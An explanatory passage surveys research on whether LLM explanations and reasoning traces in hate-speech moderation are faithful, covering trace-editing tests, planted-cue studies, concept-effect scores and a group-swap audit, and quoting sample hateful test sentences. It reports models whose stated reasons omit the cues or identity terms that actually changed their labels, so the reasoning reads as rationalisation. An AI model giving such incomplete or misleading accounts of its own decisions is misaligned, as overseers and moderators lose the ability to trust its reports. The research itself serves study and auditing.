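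A platform could use the score this way to decide which disagreements to review first. But the annotators saw the model's verdict and explanation, so a well-written explanation may have persuaded some of them. A second group that saw only the posts would show how much of the 74.8% came from persuasion. The cut-off is also lenient, because an explanation of a hateful verdict already scores 0.5 if it states a conclusion and connects it to a protected group, and any effect from masking puts it above that.

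### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

To test whether the model used the trace it generated before the label, the researcher has to edit the trace and keep the post fixed. Masking can't test this because it changes the post. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) established three common ways to edit the trace.

Suppose that a model generates this trace for the running example: "The speaker can't stand women. The words 'like you' present the person addressed as typical of them. This is contempt for a group defined by sex." The researcher can cut it after the first sentence and ask for the label immediately. Another option is to insert a mistake, such as "The speaker is annoyed by one woman's behaviour", and let the model continue from there. The researcher can also replace the whole trace with meaningless filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*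 (2025) uses a single "..." for this and scores the result as

F = 1 if the label changes, and 0 if it stays the same

If the label stays the same after text is removed from the trace, the model didn't need that text to produce the label. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the text in the original run, because it might use a trace when one is available and rely on the post when it isn't. Still, a moderator would be wrong to treat the trace as the basis of a decision that the model also makes without it.

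A label can also stay the same while the model becomes much less certain. *LIFT* (2025) therefore measures the fall in the log-probability of the answer a when one step of the trace r changes:

effect of step i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the trace with step i altered. Again using invented probabilities, if the probability of "hateful" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the effect is 0.05. If it falls to 0.55, the effect is 0.55, although the label is still "hateful".

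The 2023 paper found that how much answers depended on the trace varied considerably between tasks and had little to do with the accuracy gained from reasoning. Answers depended most on the trace for sets of algebra and logic questions. The paper suggests that the models couldn't answer these well without writing out the steps. By the same logic, traces should matter less for hate speech, since an LLM can often label a post correctly without reasoning first.

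The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), cutting off the end of a trace changed fewer answers than inserting a wrong value. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) altered numbers in traces for competition mathematics problems. Changes made before the model had settled on its answer did far more damage than changes made afterward. The later part of the trace often included passages in which the model appeared to question or recheck its answer, but these had almost no effect on the answer. If moderation traces behave similarly, a passage that weighs whether "women like you" refers to one person or a group may come after the model has effectively settled on a label. A researcher who edited only that passage would find no effect, but might find one by editing the first sentence.

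### Hateful playlist requests

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few trace experiments that involve hate. They had Qwen3-4B decide whether to comply with requests that another LLM had written for a music assistant, some of which broke a policy on hate or on other harm. After they removed the requests that Qwen3-4B misjudged, the hate set contained 718, of which 256 broke the policy.

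One request was for a playlist to celebrate fascist history. The original trace described the request as hate speech and ended with a decision to refuse. Li and colleagues kept the first half of the trace, inserted the flawed claim that music preferences are subjective and that controversial songs might inspire some people, and let the model generate the rest. They called a case "hard" if the insertion changed the decision and "easy" if it didn't.

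They also measured what happened inside the model. First they subtracted its average internal activations for safe requests from those for unsafe ones, which gave a direction v that roughly represents "unsafe". They then calculated how closely the average activation h_s during each step s of the trace pointed in that direction:

α_s = cos(h_s, v)

The inserted step changed this score only briefly in easy cases, but for many steps in hard ones. A request for classic rock tunes, for instance, led to a lasting shift and a different decision. Li and colleagues interpret the trace as part of the computation in hard cases and as rationalisation in easy ones.

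The interpretation of the easy cases, that the trace did not affect the decision, is the weaker of the two. The model could generate more text after the flawed step, so it could have noticed and corrected the mistake. In that case, it would have used the trace to reach the right decision. The researchers could separate these possibilities by asking for the decision immediately after the flawed step.

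The lasting shift in hard cases is also less surprising because Li and colleagues selected these cases for their changed decisions. The model then generated different text in them, which alone would probably make its activations differ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the "unsafe" direction may also partly represent refusal, and they calculated it with reasoning switched off. They tested only one small model, and few policy-breaking requests remained among the hard cases.

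### New traces for the same post

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters to screen users' prompts and AI responses for many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech. The 127,465 training examples came from GuardReasoner, a text-only relative of GuardReasoner-Omni. One version learned to generate a trace and then the verdict, and the other learned to generate only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, respectively, so the traces did not improve accuracy.

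Na also had a reasoning model generate new traces for the same inputs, and the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of them. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state just before the verdict gave "harmful" a confidence of about 0.67, both at that point and early in the trace. Na concludes that the verdict is fixed before the model generates the trace. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that, for a model that also accepts images, new traces changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

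These results are suggestive, but generating a new trace is a much smaller change than corrupting one. A model might generate twenty traces for the running example that all mention contempt for women. The label would then be the same every time, even if it depended entirely on that reason. We would expect low figures if the trace has no effect, but also if the model reliably generates the same argument. To find out which is true, Na could give the model a trace that argues for the opposite verdict.

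*GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, gives some evidence that traces affect labels. It compared GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1 with their "thinking mode" on and off. For both models, switching it on gave only a small, inconsistent benefit on one of the benchmark's two tasks and lowered nearly all the main scores on the other, which means that some decisions changed. *GMP* suggests that the models may have overthought rules they only had to apply literally. A trace can therefore make a decision worse, which is another reason not to use accuracy as a test of whether a trace matters.

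### When the label changes

If inserting the sentence about one woman's behaviour changes the running example's label from "hateful" to "non-hateful", then text in the trace can influence the decision. This result would not show that the original trace was faithful.

The inserted sentence is itself an argument, and the model may have followit simply because it was there. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted short pieces of reasoning into models' traces, such as a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein. The insertions changed the outputs, but the models didn't report this influence. If an inserted sentence changes a classifier's label, the explanation written afterwards could therefore leave that sentence out.

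An edit can also change the label by accident, because it disrupts the format or leaves two sentences that contradict each other. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) controls for this in arithmetic problems by pairing each edit that should change the answer with a placebo edit that keeps the meaning. In hate speech detection, the placebo could replace "contempt for women" with "scorn for women". If the placebo changes the label about as often as the real edit, the test has mostly measured the model's sensitivity to wording.

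Even a well-controlled edit can't show whether the trace left something out. Suppose the word "women" makes a model more likely to generate a trace about contempt, and that trace then leads to the label "hateful". Removing the trace would change the label, which would show that the trace affected the decision. But the model might generate much the same trace for "I love women", and the trace wouldn't reveal that the identity term had prompted it. Li and colleagues make the same general point that a model which depends on its trace may still use reasoning the trace doesn't express.

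*SIFT* (2026) formally defines a trace as faithful if the computation it describes caused the answer, and notes that no one can observe this directly. Researchers have to approximate it, for example by planting a decisive cue that they know the trace doesn't mention.

More structured traces would at least make the edits easier to control. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese abusive speech, requires models to state six items in their reasoning, including the target, the author's stance and the final label, and a program can check each one against the correct answer. This catches a model that reaches the right label with the wrong target, but *VARM-Bench* says that checkable reasoning doesn't give access to the model's internal computation. A researcher could also change only the target in the trace, from "women" to "one person", and see whether the label changes.

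### Asking the model to stand by its reasons

Mothilal and colleagues question the model about its explanation instead of editing anything. They measure a property they first called "human-aligned faithfulness" and later renamed "argument-based consistency". The new name is more accurate because their standard is how a rational person with all the relevant information would justify a verdict, and they don't try to find out how the model reached its own.

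The test has three stages:

1. The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. The program shows the model the text and these reasons, and asks whether the verdict needs further support, either from the text itself or from outside knowledge. Ideally, it needs none.
3. If the verdict was "toxic", the program asks about each reason separately, and ideally each one is sufficient by itself. If the verdict was "non-toxic", the program leaves out one reason at a time and asks whether the rest are enough. Ideally they aren't, because a text is safe only if nothing in it is toxic.

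Six measures combine the probabilities of the generated words with how similar the reasons are in meaning. SoS measures how confident the model is in its first reasons and how relevant they are, and DiS measures how much those reasons differ from one another. UII measures how much the model adds from the text in the second stage, and UEI how much it adds from outside knowledge, so lower scores are better for both. RS measures whether each reason for a toxic verdict is sufficient, and RN whether each reason for a non-toxic one is necessary.

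Mothilal and colleagues tested four models on five datasets. These are the results for HateXplain:

| Measure | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoS | 0.611 | 0.562 | 0.702 | 0.546 |
| DiS | 0.274 | 0.294 | 0.353 | 0.297 |
| UII | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.624 | 0.500 |
| UEI | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.640 | 0.516 |
| RS | 0.039 | 0.372 | 0.115 | 0.036 |
| RN | 0.055 | 0.119 | 0.073 | 0.240 |

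All four models gave relevant reasons at first, and Llama-70B did best. In most cases, it confirmed for more than 90% of the texts that its reasons were enough and added nothing, so its UII and UEI, which look like the worst in the table, cover fewer than 10%. Llama-8B was much less consistent. Across the datasets, it indicated for about 40% to 60% of texts that no more reasons were needed, yet it added some for at least 80%.

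When asked whether outside knowledge was needed, the other two models gave irrelevant responses more than half the time on average, such as repeating that the text was toxic. Ministral-8B has the best RN, but only because it nearly always answered that the remaining reasons were insufficient, whatever its verdict.

The low RS and RN scores are harder to interpret, because the ideal behind them is debatable. Suppose a model calls the running example toxic because it expresses strong dislike and because it is directed at women. Neither reason is sufficient alone, since "I really can't stand cauliflower" expresses strong dislike and "I love women" is about women. A model that answered "no" to both questions in the third stage would be right but get a low RS. The ideal for non-toxic verdicts has a similar weakness. Being about a vegetable is enough to make the cauliflower sentence harmless, so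 a second reason, such as the absence of threats, isn't necessary. Some of Llama-70B's low scores could therefore reflect sensible answers.

Mothilal and colleagues checked that their scores behave as intended, but they acknowledge that they have no human judgments or comparable measures to validate them against. Computing the scores also requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

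The consistency of a model's answers doesn't establish whether its explanation is faithful. A model that flags every mention of "women" but gives contempt as its reason could confirm that reason whenever a user asks, and the explanation would still be false. Another model might give an accurate reason and then misunderstand the follow-up question, as the smaller models often seem to have done. That inconsistency would show a problem with the second answer, but not necessarily with the first. The later answers come from new runs of the model, which can't change what produced the original label.

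*RFEval* (2026) uses consistency as only one part of its test for faithfulness. It counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer agree both before and after an edit, and the edit changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. The model that flags every mention of "women" might give reasoning that agrees with its label before the edit. It would fail the test if it kept the same label after being given a trace arguing that the post is harmless, because the reasoning would then contradict the label.

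## Testing whether explanations mention what changed the decision

A model can give clear and consistent reasons for a label and still leave out the word that decided it. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature of the input and, if the label changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that feature. Suppose a model labels "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful and "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful. Only the group differs, so the group must have changed the label. If the model's only reason for the first label is that the post is part of a personal quarrel, its explanation is incomplete.

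HateXScore's masking test can't detect this, because it alters only the words that an explanation quotes. But the new test covers only the features a researcher thinks of changing. LLMs can also give the same post different labels on different runs, so the researcher has to rule out chance as the reason a label changed. And an explanation that names the feature isn't necessarily faithful, since models often repeat parts of their input that had no effect on the label.

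*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that the hate speech labels given by four LLMs sometimes flipped. How often this happened depended on the marker, the ethnicity and the size of the model. The paper did not check whether the models' explanations mentioned the markers. Most research that also checks explanations uses multiple-choice questions.

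### Planted cues

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for reasoning traces in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing worked examples, with the answer options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). The models often chose (A) for the new question even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasoning for it that never mentioned the pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

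In a second experiment, on social stereotypes, the models had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying. A model that relied on a stereotype could cite this evidence instead of the stereotype, and some explanations did hide social bias this way.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models, trained to reason before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeats the design, gives wordings for several of them, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer supposedly given in an earlier conversation, and metadata containing an answer key. Studies of this type usually count only the answers that changed:

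mention rate = changed answers whose trace names the hint / all changed answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions and for hints from seemingly improper sources. But *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek R1 with hints such as a professor's opinion. A model's mention rate therefore depends heavily on the hint.

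Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also looked at answers that stayed the same. They gave the model 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Without hints, it solved all but one. They then added a developer's note giving (A) as the correct answer, which was true for some puzzles and false for the rest. They counted how often the reasoning trace contained signs of rechecking, such as the word "double-check" or a search for other arrangements.

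| Note points to | Traces that mention the note | Traces with rechecking, no note | Traces with rechecking, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 of 146 | 62.3% | 45.2% |
| A wrong answer | 283 of 299 | 62.9% | 99.7% |

The false note switched DeepSeek R1 from a correct answer to (A) in 31 cases, and the trace mentioned the note in 30 of them, which is almost perfect by the usual count. But correct notes, which almost never appeared in the trace, reduced rechecking by 17 percentage points, so they affected what the model generated even though they didn't change its answers.

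The results for false notes also show why mentioning a note is weak evidence that it changed the answer. The model mentioned false notes 283 times but adopted their answer in only 31 cases. It usually solved the puzzle first, noticed that the note contradicted its solution, and then discussed the contradiction. Correct notes caused no contradiction, so there was nothing to discuss. If moderation models behave similarly, a note that other users reported a post might appear in the trace mainly when the model was about to call the post harmless.

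Traces can also leave out steps when nobody has planted a cue. Barez and colleagues describe a case from the research behind *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025). A model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the change.

### Estimating the effect of each concept

Planted cues show whether a trace leaves out one particular influence. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare all the main concepts in a question. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs, and when they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the new woman in 70%. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

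For each concept, Matton and colleagues calculate two scores. The causal effect (CE) is the average change in the model's answers when another LLM rewrites the question with a different value for that concept:

CE = (1/n) Σ D_KL( P(answer | changed question) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

Here n is the number of changed versions, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. As an invented example, suppose a model labels the running example hateful in 30% of runs, and in 90% of runs after "trans people" replaces "women". The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79, so the choice of group has a large effect.

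A concept's explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present it as a reason, counting explanations for both the original and the changed questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across a question's concepts. It is high when the explanations cite concepts with large effects more often than concepts with small effects.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent.

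| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE, EE | GPT-4o: CE, EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE, EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect. Claude's score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) is harder to interpret because all three of its effects round to 0.03, leaving almost no difference in CE for the explanations to match. Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information between questions, so the 0.45 probably comes largely from the other questions.

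All three models nearly always answered that the question couldn't be decided, and the two GPT models explained that it was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, the question was still ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made them more cautious, which the researchers attribute to safety training. A moderation model could likewise become more cautious when a post mentions Muslims, then give some other reason for its label.

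On 30 questions of this type, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, so a higher score doesn't mean the omissions are less harmful. On medical exam questions, all three models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

### When a trace omits a cue but still affects the label

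A model's written reasoning may determine its answer even when it leaves out a cue that influenced that answer. Training rewards correct answers, so it favours text that helps the model reach them, and naming a cue often doesn't help. An unnamed cue can still make some reasoning steps slightly more likely than others, and those steps then lead to the answer.

Suppose that a model starts its trace by treating a sentence either as a personal quarrel or as contempt for a group. It outputs "non-hateful" with probability 0.90 after the first reading and 0.05 after the second. If "trans people" leads to the quarrel reading in 10% of runs and "women" in 40% (all invented numbers), the overall probabilities of "non-hateful" are

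trans people: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

women: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39

An editing test would show that the trace affects the label, but no trace would mention that the word "women" had made the model four times as likely to read the text as a quarrel. A researcher could check for this pattern by copying the start of a trace about women into the prompt about trans people and seeing whether the label changes.

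This is a good argument against dismissing traces as decoration, but it doesn't make them complete explanations. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to disclose the relevant causes, but don't expect it to match every internal step. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model, and in 2026 GuardReasoner-Omni still described its traces as transparent. For a moderator, the omission in the invented example would be serious because the trace leaves out a bias against protecting women.

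### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* applies the swap to hate speech using HateCheck, a set of 29 tests whose designers chose them after reviewing research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful expression, and eleven cover harmless text included for contrast. The audit uses the 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, that exist for all seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants).

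The researchers tested four LLMs in September 2026: Hy4 Preview, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had to output a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 0.95 on the full HateCheck suite. To compare groups, the researchers calculated each group's excess error:

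Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t ( e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th )

T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average error for the other six groups on the same template. If a model misses only the sentence about women, that template contributes 1 to the excess for women. If it also misses the one about immigrants, the contribution is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. If it misses all seven, the contribution is zero.

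Excess error therefore measures unequal treatment, not overall quality. SiftNinja, a commercial system that Röttger and colleagues tested, would show fairly little unequal treatment by this measure. Yet it was right on only 23% to 28% of the template sentences about each group, mainly because it labelled almost everything non-hateful.

The table gives results for the hateful templates. The second column is the share of templates whose label changed when the group changed, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

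| Model | Label changed with the group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM | 2.2% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful sentences about women, roughly one in ten, including "I really can't stand women like you" and "Women are just so sickening." The 95% interval for its excess is 5.4 to 11.2 points, and DeepSeek's is 2.3 to 6.6, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because Hy4's 32 misses are not all independent. Nine are spelling variations, and the model tended to make the same error on a sentence and its variants.

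The paper also states that Hy4 correctly labelled the same sentences when they targeted any other group, but its own figures contradict this. Hy4's label changed with the group on about 34 hateful templates. Among these, it missed the sentence about women on 30 and the one about immigrants on 15, so it must have missed both on at least 11. The problem is worst for women, but it also affects immigrants.

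The claim that this weakness has persisted since 2021 and is "structural" also goes too far. Röttger and colleagues' BERT classifier trained on the Davidson data did worst on women, but the one trained on the Founta data did worst on disabled people (37.1% correct, compared with 52.3% for women). Google's Perspective scored about 80% for every group. The two BERT models had the same architecture, so Röttger and colleagues emphasise the training data. In the newer audit, the gap is large in two models, small in the third and not clearly present in the fourth. The audit included only models from Chinese developers.

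The swap also shows that some apparent bias comes from the test suite. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points, because eight of the 13 false alarms were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

### Comparing the reasons

Hy4 labelled the running example non-hateful and gave the reason as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech, citing strong aversion to them "as a group". A simple search for the feature that changed the decision would find "gender" in the first reason and count it as a mention, but a reader couldn't tell from that reason that Hy4 would label the sentence hateful if it were about another group. Each reason could seem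 acceptable by itself, and a moderator who saw only one post would have no way to notice the difference.

The researchers coded the reasons with regular expressions, which are text search patterns. One set detects appeals to protected status, such as "as a group", "protected characteristic" or "based on" followed by religion or disability. The other detects denials that a protected group is the target, or wording that makes the statement personal, such as "personal dislike" or "toward a specific individual". A template counts as a contrast if the reason for the missed sentence contains a denial or personal wording, and the reason for a correctly labelled version cites protected status.

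Hy4 showed this contrast on 22 of the 30 templates, DeepSeek on 9 of 16 and GLM on 4 of 6. MiniMax missed only two such sentences and showed the contrast on neither. Only 4% of Hy4's reasons for the correctly labelled versions contained a denial or personal wording.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between groups, because it also compares opposite labels. An explanation for a non-hateful label has to give a reason why the sentence is harmless, and "this is personal" is an obvious one. Hy4's misses on immigrants are a fairer comparison. The explanations for those misses contained a denial or personal wording in 60% of cases, compared with 73% for women, and with only 15 and 30 templates this difference could easily be chance. The patterns also exaggerate the difference slightly, since they count "toward a woman" as personal but not "toward a Muslim". A better control would be to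 tell the model that the sentence about trans people is non-hateful and ask it to explain why. If that explanation also cited personal dislike, the wording would reflect the label more than the group.

The researchers treat each reason as the criterion the model states, not as the cause of the label, and cite Turpin and colleagues, among others, on how explanations can differ from a model's internal process. The prompt's format supports this caution because it puts the reason after the label, although a hidden reasoning trace could have come before both, since the researchers left each model's reasoning settings at their defaults. Only the swap provides evidence about causes. The reasons still matter because a moderator might read them and apply a stricter standard to abuse of women than to abuse of other groups.

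Another result in the paper suggests that the models don't follow the stated criterion. All four mislabelled the same 26 sentences in HateCheck, 24 of which abuse individuals or targets that aren't protected groups. One of these is "You are human garbage", which all four labelled hateful. If Hy4 consistently treated personal abuse as non-hateful, it would have labelled this sentence correctly. The comparison isn't exact, since "human garbage" is harsher than "can't stand".

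Some of the missed sentences can reasonably be read as personal. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion. DeepSeek and GLM treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat to an individual, and some readers would agree. But for every sentence in HateCheck, at least four of five trained annotators had chosen the label its designers intended. The personal reading also doesn't justify missing "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

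### Adding a definition to the prompt

The models might have missed these sentences because the original prompt never defined hate speech. The researchers therefore reran the templates with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6 and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5.

The definition clearly didn't close the gap, but it could have narrowed it, although the paper describes the gap as unchanged. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition could have removed most of DeepSeek's gap or none of it. Most of the remaining misses showed the same contrast in reasons as before (20 of 27 for Hy4 and 8 of 9 for DeepSeek).

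The same definition made Hy4 worse at protecting immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and adding it raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had previously caught, and gave as its reason that the definition doesn't list immigrants. These explanations do name what changed the decision, since the labels changed when the definition was added. But the same model's explanations can fail to name a different influence. For women, changing the group changed the label, but Hy4 cited personal dislike.

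A platform could run this kind of check without access to the model's internals by swapping the group in a sample of posts and comparing both the labels and the reasons. Attribution to identity terms measures something slightly different, because deleting "women" shows what the word contributes, but not whether "trans people" would have contributed more. The models' confidence scores are little help in finding the affected posts, since the models were about as confident in their errors on women as in their errors on other groups.

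### Seven systems and identical sentences

A label can also depend on which system a platform uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, the LLMs GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, and Google's Perspective. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a standard phrase, sometimes followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. They also used neutral and positive sentences to test for false alarms.

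Average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Some groups varied more than others:

| System | Hateful sentences about "Christians" | The same sentences about "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
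| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

Scores in the same column are hard to compare because the systems don't use a common scale. Some systems report their confidence that a text is prohibited, while the LLMs rate the text on a numerical scale. A score of 0.588 from one system and 0.970 from another could lead to the same decision if each platform chose a suitable threshold.

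Differences along a row are more informative, since only the group changes. OpenAI's service lowered its score by about 0.40 when "woke people" replaced "Christians", while Mistral's score barely changed. A platform might want this drop, because religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" usually isn't. Fasching and Lelkes included unprotected groups partly to find out how each system distinguishes them from protected ones.

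Gender wasn't especially poorly protected in their results. Its average across systems was 0.769, close to 0.786 for race and well above 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. But the gender category combines nine groups, and a statement about "all" or "some" members of a group is harder to mistake for a remark about one person than "women like you" is. That difference in wording may be why the gap appears in the HateCheck audit and not here.

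The two moderation services and Perspective return scores without written reasons, so a moderator could see that two posts scored differently but would have no stated criterion to compare. An LLM gives a criterion with each label, but that criterion can change with the group, as it did in Hy4's reasons.

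## Written rationales and token scores on the same posts

A platform could show a moderator both word scores and an LLM's own reasons for the same post, and the two might point to different words. In the running example, a deletion method might rank "women" first while an LLM names "can't stand". Few researchers have compared the two on hate speech. Most comparisons ask the LLM for a list of words rather than an argument, because a program can test a list the same way it tests a heatmap.

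### Joining computed words with an LLM's words

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) combines written rationales and token scores in one explanation. It uses 6,004 posts in Hindi, 4,492 in Telugu and 6,334 in English. Three annotators per language marked the words that made a post hateful. Agreement was only moderate to substantial at first, so the researchers gave the annotators more guidance and had them redo the work, which raised the overall kappa to between 0.81 and 0.85. These annotations are a more consistent reference than HateXplain's, although some of the original disagreement may have been genuine.

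The computed half of the explanation comes from an encoder classifier. The program runs it on every sequence g of one, two or three neighbouring words and compares the output f with the output for the full post:

Δ(g) = | f(post) − f(g) |

A word's score is a weighted sum of its average differences:

E(t) = 0.5 × Δ̄₁(t) + 0.3 × Δ̄₂(t) + 0.2 × Δ̄₃(t)

For example, Δ̄₂(t) is the average of Δ over the two-word sequences that contain t. The program then divides each score by the sum of the scores.

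As printed, this formula ranks words backwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the running example has a 0.90 probability of being hateful. Sequences containing "women" come fairly close to that by themselves, with average differences of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.22, so "women" scores 0.40. Sequences containing "really" are mostly harmless, so their differences might be 0.85, 0.83 and 0.75, and "really" would score 0.82. The formula makes sense if f(g) is the output after the program removes g, which fits the paper's description of Δ as a "drop". The results also suggest the program works this way. On English posts, removing the top-scored words from a standard classifier's input lowered its confidence slightly more than removing LIME's (0.684 against 0.650).

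The other half comes from Llama 3.1, which receives the post and lists the hateful words. The final explanation is the union of the two sets. Rehman and colleagues also define their overlap, which is the IoU from ERASER applied to two explanations:

agreement = |X ∩ L| / |X ∪ L|

Here X is the set of words from the classifier and L is the set from Llama. The paper reports no agreement values, so it is unclear how often the two sources chose the same words.

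The next table compares each source with the combination. The n-gram rows are for classifiers trained with human highlights.

| Language and source | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, n-gram scores | 0.575 | 0.301 | 0.724 | 0.075 |
| Telugu, Llama 3.1 | 0.515 | 0.281 | not measured | not measured |
| Telugu, combined | 0.623 | 0.319 | 0.746 | 0.045 |
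| Hindi, n-gram scores | 0.401 | 0.183 | 0.726 | 0.561 |
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 0.426 | 0.306 | not measured | not measured |
| Hindi, combined | 0.434 | 0.267 | 0.748 | 0.477 |
| English, n-gram scores | 0.474 | 0.220 | 0.837 | 0.080 |
| English, Llama 3.1 | 0.400 | 0.282 | not measured | not measured |
| English, combined | 0.513 | 0.309 | 0.843 | 0.051 |

The combined system has the best Token F1 in all three languages, but Llama's words may not be the reason. It also has a second stage of training, which guides the classifier's attention towards the words that its own n-gram scores select. The table has no row for this retrained classifier without Llama's words.

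Adding words can also make an explanation worse. If people marked three words and the program keeps those three plus two others, the IoU is 0.6, which counts as a match. If Llama then adds one wrong word, the IoU falls to 0.5, which is a miss. This may be why Llama alone had a better IoU F1 in Hindi, and why GPT-4o and Mistral alone slightly beat the combination in English (0.310 and 0.318). On HateXplain, the method reached an IoU F1 of 0.314 and a Token F1 of 0.587, both below SRA's scores from training a single attention head.

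Rehman and colleagues did not test whether the LLMs' words were faithful because prompted models give no probability with their answers. They could still have masked the words and counted how many labels changed. A bigger problem is that Llama's words don't come from the classifier whose decision they are supposed to explain. In Hindi, Llama labelled 51.7% of the posts correctly and the combined system's classifier 87.5%, so the two disagreed on at least 35.8% of the posts. For some of these posts, the union may combine one model's reasons with another model's label.

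The faithfulness scores for the combination are also hard to interpret. The tests keep or remove the top five tokens, but a union has no order, so it isn't obvious which five the program used. In Telugu, the average comment has 6.5 words, so removing five leaves very little. In Hindi, keeping only the selected words lowered the probability by 48 points, compared with only 21 for LIME on a BERT model trained the HateXplain way.

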